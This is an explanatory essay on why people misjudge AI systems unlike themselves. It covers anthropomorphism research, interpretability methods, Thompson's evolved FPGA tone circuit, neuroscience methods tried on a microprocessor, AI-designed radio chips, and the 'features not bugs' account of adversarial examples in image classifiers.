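# Understanding and testing AI systems that do not work the way people do

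## Why people misjudge systems unlike themselves

Developers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They choose a general form for the system and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the system repeatedly until it scores well. Nobody specifies how the finished system should do its task, and often nobody knows how it does it. Researchers can try to find out by testing the system, which means giving it chosen inputs and recording its outputs, or by studying what happens inside it between input and output, which is called interpretability.

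Anyone trying to understand or test an AI system has to start from some idea of what they are likely to find. People usually take that idea from the minds they know best, their own and those of other people. They therefore expect human-like structure, meaning that the system's behaviour or inner workings are organised in a way a person could predict by assuming that it perceives, reasons, learns or errs as people do. Systems sometimes have this structure, but often they don't, and then a tester can miss a fault that no person would have, or an ability that takes a form not found in people.

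### Using one's own mind as the model

Philosophers disagree about how people predict one another. One answer is simulation theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). On this view, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining the board from the other side, taking on the opponent's goals and beliefs, deciding what she would do, and expecting the opponent to do the same. She needs no general knowledge of what makes people act. On the rival view, called theory-theory, she does have such knowledge, as tacit rules like "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want". Theory-theory is like using aerodynamics to work out how an aeroplane will behave, while simulation is like testing a model aeroplane, except that the predictor's own mind already serves as the model. Many theorists now think that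 people do some of both.

When people simulate another mind, by default they attribute to it whatever they would think or want themselves. To correct for a difference, they have to notice it and then set aside their own preferences. This takes effort, so simulation theorists expect egocentric errors to be common.

People can usually predict other people by analogy with themselves. They have the same kind of body and senses, go through the same long childhood, and learn language and most other things from people who learned in the same way. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, adds an evolutionary reason. Complex biological machinery depends on many genes working together. If it takes six genes, and one individual in ten carries each of them, only one in a million will carry all six, which is too rare for natural selection to have much effect.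 Complex machinery, including the machinery of the brain, can therefore build up only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Commenters under the essay disputed how strict this rule is. One noted that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population carries its partner gene, as long as it does no harm alone. Some species also keep several distinct forms in lasting balance. But prediction by analogy can work without strict universality, as long as people differ much less from each other than from the other things they try to predict.

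*Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research relevant to children's use of voice assistants, summarises a widely cited theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues. The theory holds that people reason about non-human things the same way they reason about each other, starting from what they know of themselves and of humans in general. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, a human-like shape, voice or gesture brings that knowledge to mind more readily. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which strengthening people's motivation to master their surroundings, for instance by making a non-human agent seem unpredictable, led them to see more humanity in it. If this carries over to AI, people will be most tempted to humanise the systems they understand least.

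Training in the field doesn't seem to stop people from describing AI systems in human terms. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. Vocabulary is only indirect evidence of belief, since a researcher may write that a model "knows" something just for brevity. Ibrahim and Cheng are concerned that the assumptions that come with these terms, though often useful, may narrow what researchers try.

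### Whether a different kind of mind must be hard to understand

Two people can understand each other's plans about a coffee cup because the cup means much the same to both and they have similar means of getting one. *Gemini modeling*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI do what people intend), treats such understanding as a special kind of modelling, named after the twins of the zodiac. People use their own capacity to believe and to care to work out what follows from another person's belief or wish. When they picture a falling tree, they use only a sense of forces and their effects.

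This idea leads to a dilemma about any future AI that could do nearly everything a competent person can. If its abilities come from the same sources as human abilities, most of which nobody can yet spell out, people could understand it roughly as they understand each other. But they could also enlarge it, copy it and connect the copies, and its abilities might soon far exceed their own. If its abilities come from different sources, people can't use their own minds as a model for it, because the consequences of a goal or a concept depend on the rest of the mind around it. They would be left with knowledge of how the system has behaved so far, which is shallow and tends to fail when the system meets a new kind of situation. They could still try to work out an explicit theory of how the system works, but they have not managed that for their own minds, to which they have much better access.

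The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to simulation theory, the view that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. He remarked that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that a person needs a theory to simulate something radically different, such as a bridge, but not to simulate another person. So people need a theory to simulate a system that shares little with them.

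Engineers predict the behaviour of bridges very well, though bridges are nothing like people, so being unlike us does not by itself make a system unpredictable. A system is opaque when we lack a good theory of it. We mostly lack one for present neural networks, but researchers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. Some tasks also determine the behaviour whatever the mechanism, so anyone who can add knows what a working calculator will show. Likeness to people is a matter of degree, and most actual systems fall somewhere in between. The claim that unfamiliar systems are harder to predict in new situations is plausible, though it seems to us to need checking case by case. We can always try to predict another person by imagining ourselves in the new situation, but for an unfamiliar system we have only the record of what it did in earlier ones.

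People project more than feelings onto AI systems. Many also assume that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a stake in its own survival. Eric Drexler argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI systems could turn out like us but need not, because they lack the evolutionary history that gave animals these traits. He considers even the standard models of the rational agent anthropomorphic, because their inventors meant them as idealised people.

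### What optimisation selects for

A small example helps here. Imagine a neural network that sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. This one takes in the words of a review as numbers, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, and ends with a single number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the reviewer liked the place. The outcome depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The toy network might have a few thousand. Its developers start with random ones, feed in reviews whose verdicts they know, and measure the error, or loss, L. Then an algorithm, gradient descent, moves each parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

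new θ = θ − η × (∂L/∂θ)

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss rises as θ increases slightly. After enough repetitions, the network sorts reviews well. Evolutionary search is cruder. A program generates many candidate designs, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered or recombined copies of the best.

In both procedures, what survives depends only on the score. The loss in the example depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score, even if one has a separate section for handling the word "not" and in the other every number contributes a little to every task. Human engineers divide machines into parts with separate jobs because they have to understand, test and repair them. Nothing in gradient descent corresponds to that need. Nor does the score favour the concepts a person would use. If the unhappy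 customers in the training set happened to write about parking, the network may come to treat "parking" as a bad sign, whatever the food was like. But the score doesn't penalise familiar structure, so optimisation may well arrive at the solution a person would choose if that solution also scores well and small steps lead to it.

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would evolve to restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Michael Wade later created in the laboratory the rare conditions under which selection acts on whole groups, and the adult animals evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The biologists had overlooked this outcome because a human planner facing a shortage would never think of it, but natural selection doesn't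 produce solutions in the order a person would think of them. A single case picked in hindsight doesn't show how often such guesses go wrong, but it does show that people can mistake their own way of thinking for a fact about biology.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from an enormous quantity of human text, but not in the way a child learns to talk. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, a model predicts the next word of a passage and an algorithm adjusts the parameters towards the right answer, trillions of times over. Human text carries traces of how people reason and the mistakes they make. A model that predicts it well may take on some of the same organisation, or may produce the same words by a different process, and readers can't tell which from the words alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language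 Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the reader of fluent machine text to someone who sees a face in a cloud, and calls the effect "linguistic pareidolia".

### Two opposite errors

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways people misjudge AI systems. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to a system without adequate evidence. Anthropocentrism is treating the human way of doing a task as the only real way, and so overlooking competence that takes another form.

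An article in the magazine Asterisk on what AI researchers could learn from the study of animals gives an example of each mistake. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to add, subtract and tell the time by tapping his hoof. His owner anthropomorphized him, sincerely believing he could do these things, but an investigation showed that Hans got his answers from the face and posture of whoever asked the question. Experimenters made the opposite mistake with gibbons. They laid tools on the ground, and when the gibbons left them there, they concluded that gibbons were poor tool users. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up off a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them without trouble.

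Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a given test, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study people allow for both possibilities, whereas those who study language models mostly look for success without competence. They distinguish two forms of anthropocentrism. One is overlooking auxiliary factors, such as panic, that have nothing to do with the ability being tested but can make a capable system fail. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a successful method because it isn't the human one. Birds surprised ornithologists in a related way, by being clever without a neocortex, the part of the brain that people associate with cleverness.

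Human thought is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language, and language models learn from humans, so it is an obvious standard for judging them. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to begin with it, but object to using it as the definition of what counts. That seems right, though researchers still have the harder job of deciding, for each strange method, whether it is general or only happened to fit the test.

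### Eight expectations

People bring a good many expectations to AI systems from their experience of each other and of machines that people have designed. Eight of them have failed in ways that researchers have since examined closely:

- The parts of a system have separate jobs.
- A system that recognises something uses the cues that a person would use.
- Great skill at a task excludes gross blunders at it.
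- The concepts that a system works with have names we know.
- A system's account of its method describes its method.
- Right answers rest on a coherent picture of the subject.
- Success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones.
- A lesson teaches what the teacher meant it to teach.

Each of these has a sensible basis. A person who can do calculus can nearly always do long division, so an examiner can save time by not testing it.

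### Tools for looking inside a network

Some of these expectations can be wrong without a system's answers showing it, so researchers need ways to examine how the system produces those answers. The restaurant-review network is enough to introduce the main methods.

Suppose the network's middle layer has 100 components. For any given review, each component computes a number, called its activation, and together these numbers form a list, or vector, a. A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as the reviewer complaining about the price. Sometimes a single component tracks a feature, but often the feature is spread across several. For example, when a reviewer complains about the price, component 3 goes up, component 41 goes up half as much, and component 77 goes down. This pattern is a direction d in the space of all possible activations, and how far a points along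 d measures how strongly the feature is present.

A probe is a simple model that reads a chosen property out of the activations. For example, a researcher labels a thousand reviews by hand according to whether they complain about the price, records the 100 activations for each, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on reviews that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry that information. A probe can't show whether the network uses it.

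To test whether part of a system affects its verdicts, a researcher has to change that part. Ablation means removing a part or holding it constant to see what changes. The researcher might hold component 41 at its average value, or remove the part of the activations a that lies along the direction d, and then check whether the verdicts on expensive restaurants improve. In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of d to the activations for a review that never mentions money, so that a becomes a + αd, and checks whether the verdict drops as α grows. If it does, the direction affects the verdict, at least when the activations are changed artificially.

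Both methods can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off part of a language model, other components sometimes took over its function, so an important part could look useless. Researchers have also found many separate clusters of components that do the same thing. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes alter the model's information about that concept by changing a different place.

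Probing, and steering along a direction found by a probe, have a further limit: the researcher must already have thought of the property. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get round this. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of features from a long list, of which only a few may be active at a time:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero

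In the example, the list might have 2,000 entries, with perhaps ten in use for any one review. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to interpret them after training. A researcher might find that the reviews that activate feature 812 most all complain about waiting, and label it "slow service". That label is a guess, because the feature might respond to any mention of minutes and hours, including a happy customer's three-hour lunch. The researcher can check by trying such reviews and then steering or ablating the feature. Some features fit no label anyone can think of.

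## An evolved circuit with no separable parts

A mechanic repairing a radio expects to find a tuner, an amplifier and a loudspeaker, and looks for the one that has stopped working. This way of describing a machine, called functional decomposition, divides it into parts with separate roles that affect each other mainly through those roles. The inner workings of each part hardly matter to the rest, so the mechanic can fit a different type of amplifier without touching the tuner. Most things people design can be described this way. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to produce an electronic circuit that did its job almost perfectly but had no such division into parts.

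### How Thompson evolved the circuit

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that software can rewire. His had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its neighbours, combines them using a simple logical rule such as AND or OR, and passes signals on. Memory on the chip stores each cell's rule and connections. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, with one input and one output, so 1,800 bits (18 per cell) specified a complete circuit.

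In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson explains that the circuit had to tell apart two tones. Both were square waves, which switch between high and low, one at 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) and the other at 10 kHz. Ideally the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock, which ticks at a fixed rate, or a capacitor, which takes a known time to charge. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. The circuit's cells react within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, at least tens of thousands of times longer.

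To score a candidate, a computer loaded its 1,800 bits onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the integrator's reading for burst t, then

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

The score rises with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The vertical bars remove the sign, so it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output. Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂ to 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973 so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both set to 1, the search got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, but those experiments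 failed. He stresses that a score has to reward very small improvements.

The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the program kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, giving the best circuit, on average, twice as many offspring as a middle-ranked one. It often spliced two parents' strings together, and it made an average of 2.7 random changes per string. The run took two to three weeks.

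None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 650, its output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. The response to the 1 kHz tone was almost perfect by generation 1,100, but later generations lost it. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms. By generation 2,800, the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and its only remaining defect was some rapid glitching. It looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output didn't visibly change over the next thousand generations.

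Thompson remarks that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The chip's makers intended each cell to work as a two-state logic gate, but a cell is physically an amplifier made of a few transistors. It behaves like a gate only if the designer follows certain rules, in particular that signals may feed back into earlier cells only at set moments. The score did not depend on following those rules, and the result was an analogue system, with voltages that varied continuously in time, made of parts meant for digital logic.

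### Which cells mattered

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops, so a wiring diagram explained little. Thompson first traced every path by which a cell could affect the output, which ruled out about half the cells. He then used ablation to find the largest set of cells the circuit could do without. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 (he calls this "clamping") and scored the circuit again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and picked another.

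Clamping any one of some cells in the top left corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but clamping them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to check these cells himself, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time for an occasional spike.

Thompson ended up with 32 cells. A few, shaded grey in his diagram, had no connected path by which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he clamped them. Clamping most of these cells had little effect, but clamping one in the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. He suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram shows neither, so anyone who relied on it would have discarded cells that the circuit needed.

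### What happens during a pulse

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis. When a circuit does its job well, they argued, its inputs and outputs mostly reflect the job and reveal little about the mechanism. The analyst has to look inside, or observe the circuit under abnormal conditions. They listed a range of tactics:

- Measure internal signals, change the temperature or supply voltage, replace parts, or inject signals from outside.
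- Apply mathematics to any part simple enough for it.
- Simulate the circuit, which also shows how far it depends on physical details that the simulation leaves out.
- Rebuild it from different components.
- Track its power consumption, which in this type of chip depends on how fast the internal voltages are changing.
- Pick up its electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver.
- Study its evolutionary ancestors, since a mechanism may be easier to see when it has just appeared than after long refinement.
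- Compare it with slightly different successful circuits in the same population.

They first drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The diagram had three regions, which they called A, B and C. In many of the gates, one input could make the others irrelevant. An AND gate, for instance, gives 0 whenever either input is 0. When the circuit's input was high, gates like this cut every feedback loop in A and B. Both regions settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input went low. Region C, which supplied the output, had a feedback loop that could hold its value steady.

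Next they tried single pulses. A pulse is the high half of one cycle, so it lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The circuit had evolved on continuous tones, but it also responded correctly to a single pulse. The output was high after a short pulse and low after a long one. It changed only after the pulse ended, and reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds.

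This astonished them. A and B had frozen at the start of the pulse and C was steady throughout, so the circuit appeared to be doing nothing during the pulse. Yet almost immediately after the pulse ended, the circuit's output depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

The researchers tested for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They brought many internal signals out to a pin, one at a time, which sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they were trying to observe. But they managed to watch at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and none of them changed during a pulse. Glitches too short to show up at a pin might still have been circulating, so they built a detector for these out of two cells of the chip, but it found none. Neither a software simulation nor a version they built from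 separate chips ever reproduced the circuit's ability, but both indicated that nothing should be happening during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors, starting with the first one in the run that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

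In the final circuit, region A also starts to oscillate when a pulse ends, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the pulse's length. B and C convert this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced the conversion in simulation. The conversion depends on exact delays in the connections from A to B and C, and the grey cells all lie on or right beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells, so these cells probably matter because they fine-tune the timing.

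Thompson and Layzell could not find what sets A's starting state. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the chip's own operation, and metastability, in which a component stays for a while between its two states. They guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

### Replacing "how does it work?" with narrower questions

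Thompson and Layzell argued that it may not be possible to identify the parts of an evolved system and say what each one does, which is what many people mean by understanding a machine. In that case, they argued, the analyst should ask precise questions about the system's behaviour instead. Their description does assign some roles, such as C holding the output steady while the rest of the circuit oscillates. But just after a pulse, C's behaviour is hard to separate from that of A and B. The timing also depends on a physical effect that doesn't belong to any particular cell, so the circuit has no separate timer that could be replaced.

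Thompson and Layzell most wanted to answer a practical engineering question, whether the circuit would keep working. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, perhaps permanently, without any outside cause. Evolutionary search can't weed these out because its tests have to be short. Thompson's circuit, however, returns to the same fixed logical state every time the input goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second while a tone is playing. A slow drift in its logical state therefore can't build up, and Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. They didn't need to know how the circuit measures time, only the well-established fact that it resets in this way. The argument isn't conclusive, since the unknown effect does carry some information across the reset, and it doesn't cover outside changes such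 as ageing or a hot room.

### Testing the methods on a chip with known parts

If researchers fail to find separate parts in a system, it may have none, or their methods may be unable to find them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that certainly has parts, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A simulation of the chip's 3,510 main transistors is accurate enough to run old video games, so Jonas and Kording used three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

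Neuroscientists often learn about a brain region from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording likewise disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game, so it would be wrong to conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

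Methods based on correlation were not much better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. This revealed some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but knowing about these signals does little to explain how the processor computes.

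Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, and describe their own use of the methods as naïve. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because a game involves too many operations at once, even when it is only starting up. Thompson and Layzell did something similar when they sent their circuit one pulse at a time. It would also have helped Jonas and Kording to know beforehand that processors contain adders, and to look for them.

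Interpreting ablations and probes in neural networks involves the same kinds of reasoning, so it requires the same caution. A component isn't necessarily specialised for an ability just because the ability disappears without it. A network may also have an orderly design that a researcher's methods fail to find.

### Constrained or free search

Thompson could have avoided much of this difficulty by allowing only circuits that follow the rules of digital design. Anyone who sets up an evolutionary search has to decide how much to restrict it in this way. A restricted search covers fewer designs, which engineers can analyse with standard methods, and they already know that designs of this kind can do such tasks. But the restriction may exclude better designs. It may even make the search harder, because engineers design conventional structures by planning the whole before the parts, and such structures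 don't necessarily improve through a series of small changes.

Human designers need such constraints. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, someone would have to work with equations for the electrical interactions among all its pieces of metal and silicon. Designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and limiting how the parts can interact. Thompson's search didn't need these limits because it tested every candidate on the chip itself. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit takes up much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

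The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range that the laboratory had gone through during the run. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

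As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would constrain the design only through the tests it had to pass. He admitted that it might not succeed, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

The manufacturer soon discontinued his type of chip, and its competitors' chips had secret configuration formats, so this line of research stopped for nearly two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, after other engineers had worked out the format of a cheap modern chip. They were still trying to recreate the tone circuit, but they had evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen frequency. When they loaded it onto three more chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third pulsed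 at a completely different frequency. They add that most researchers in the field now evolve circuits in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a chip.

Developers of neural networks face a similar choice. They can train a network to have a structure people can understand, or let training find whatever structure scores best.

### Radio chips that nobody is said to understand

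A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, which designs components for wireless chips such as antennas and filters, described a different compromise in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper by the group, explains that designers usually start from a known arrangement of standard elements and then adjust it. The group's method starts instead from the behaviour the designer wants. A neural network predicts how a given layout would handle radio signals, and an evolutionary algorithm generates and tests variations, according to the news report *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. The layouts can take almost any shape, but the search scores them with a model of the physics rather than on a particular piece of silicon, so it can't exploit the quirks of a single chip the way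 Thompson's did. It could still exploit mistakes in the model.

The Engineer reports that the resulting chips are often more efficient than existing ones, and that the method can produce circuits with an enormous range of frequencies in minutes, where conventional algorithms may take weeks. Sengupta compares one amplifier's layout to a QR code in a later article, quoted in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The prototypes reportedly beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

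Journalists also reported that nobody understands the chips. ZME Science wrote that "no one really knows why they work so well" and quoted Sengupta as saying that humans cannot understand them. In The Engineer's version of the quotation, humans "cannot really understand them". He also said that there are more possible layouts than atoms in the universe, too many for any designer to grasp, so people build chips piece by piece. The chips still obey ordinary electromagnetic theory, and a neural network can predict what a layout will do, but people can't explain what each patch of metal contributes. Thompson and Layzell understood their circuit even less, because they never identified the physical effect it relied on and their simulation of the whole circuit didn't work.

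The Princeton method sometimes produces faulty designs, which human designers still have to correct. They can do this by checking a chip's performance, even if they can't explain its shape. In their preprint *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) also combined neural networks with a genetic algorithm to lay out part of an amplifier pixel by pixel. They then built the amplifier and reported a measured peak efficiency of 51% to 63% at frequencies from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz. A buyer can rely on such figures without knowing what any pixel does, as long as the amplifier will operate under the conditions in which it was tested.

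## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

Thompson's circuit told two tones apart using a physical effect that no engineer would have planned. An image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "cat" and "truck", can also succeed by unexpected means. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make the classifier confidently choose the wrong category. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Such errors are surprising because people who watch a classifier label thousands of photographs correctly tend to assume that it looks for ears, wheels and outlines, as a person would.

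### How to fool a classifier

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and an attacker wants the network to answer "deer". The attacker changes the photograph and leaves the network's parameters, which training adjusts, as they are. The attacker calculates how the network's score for "deer" depends on each colour value in the photograph, then moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the score. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the attacker scales it back before taking another step. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and researchers often run it for 100 steps.

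There are two common ways to limit the change to an image. One caps the change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets each value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other caps the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. This lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Both limits only roughly approximate what people notice.

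Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even ones with a different design that were trained on different photographs. This would be surprising if each example exploited an accident in one network's parameters.

### Useful patterns and robust patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong because they have learned patterns that do predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or an ear over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

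They made this precise for a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done their worst:

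E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

Here δ can be any change within the attacker's limit. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't meet the second for any γ of zero or more.

For example, two measurements might both distinguish dogs from cats. The first averages +10 for dogs and −10 for cats, with a standard deviation of 5. The second averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They are equally reliable, because each average is two standard deviations from the midpoint. But an attacker who can shift either measurement by 0.2 will barely affect the first, and can change the second from a typical dog's value to a typical cat's. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of this kind and proved that a classifier in that model is vulnerable exactly to the extent that distances in the data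 differ from the distance that limits the attacker.

### Removing the fragile patterns

To test the theory, the researchers tried to separate the two kinds of feature in real photographs. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training. At each step of this training, the developers attack the current network and then adjust its parameters so that it labels the attacked images correctly. In symbols, they minimise E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] rather than E[ L(x, y) ], where L is the loss. This makes the network less likely to rely on features that an attacker can reverse.

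They then used this network to make a new version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a second one at random and gradually altered its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the first in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the altered photograph the first one's label. Only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should therefore help to predict the label, because any others come from the randomly chosen second photograph.

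Finally, they trained a new network on these "robust" images in the standard way, with no attacks. As a control, they built a second set of images the same way, but from a network without adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original test photographs, before and after attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25 or 0.5. Even a change at the larger limit, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by only about two steps out of 255.

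| Training images | Training method | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the "robust" images withstood many attacks, even though its training included no adversarial examples. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on its training data, not only on how it learns. But making the "robust" images required an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how to avoid adversarial training.

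### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For each photograph, they chose a wrong category, made an adversarial example that a standard classifier would assign to that category, and labelled it with that category. A picture that anyone would call a cat might have the label "deer". They chose the wrong categories at random in one version of the set, and in the other they always used the next category on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer".

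They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the random version scored 63.3% and the one trained on the shifted version scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and on a version simplified to nine broad categories, such as "dog" and "insect", the scores were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%, in the same order.

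New networks trained on either the random or the shifted version recognised far more real photographs than they would have by guessing, which scores about 10% on CIFAR-10. In both versions, only the faint alteration linked the label "deer" to real deer, so the alteration must have contained a pattern that real photographs of deer also have. If the alterations had exploited only accidents in the first classifier, a network trained on the random version would have done no better than guessing. One trained on the shifted version would have done even worse, because the images labelled "deer" in its training set visibly showed cats.

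Gabriel Goh, another researcher, found that the alterations also slightly affect robust features, and that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from this in the random version. This can't explain the result for the shifted version, in which the robust features mostly point to the wrong category.

The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar photographs, an attack that alters those patterns will affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

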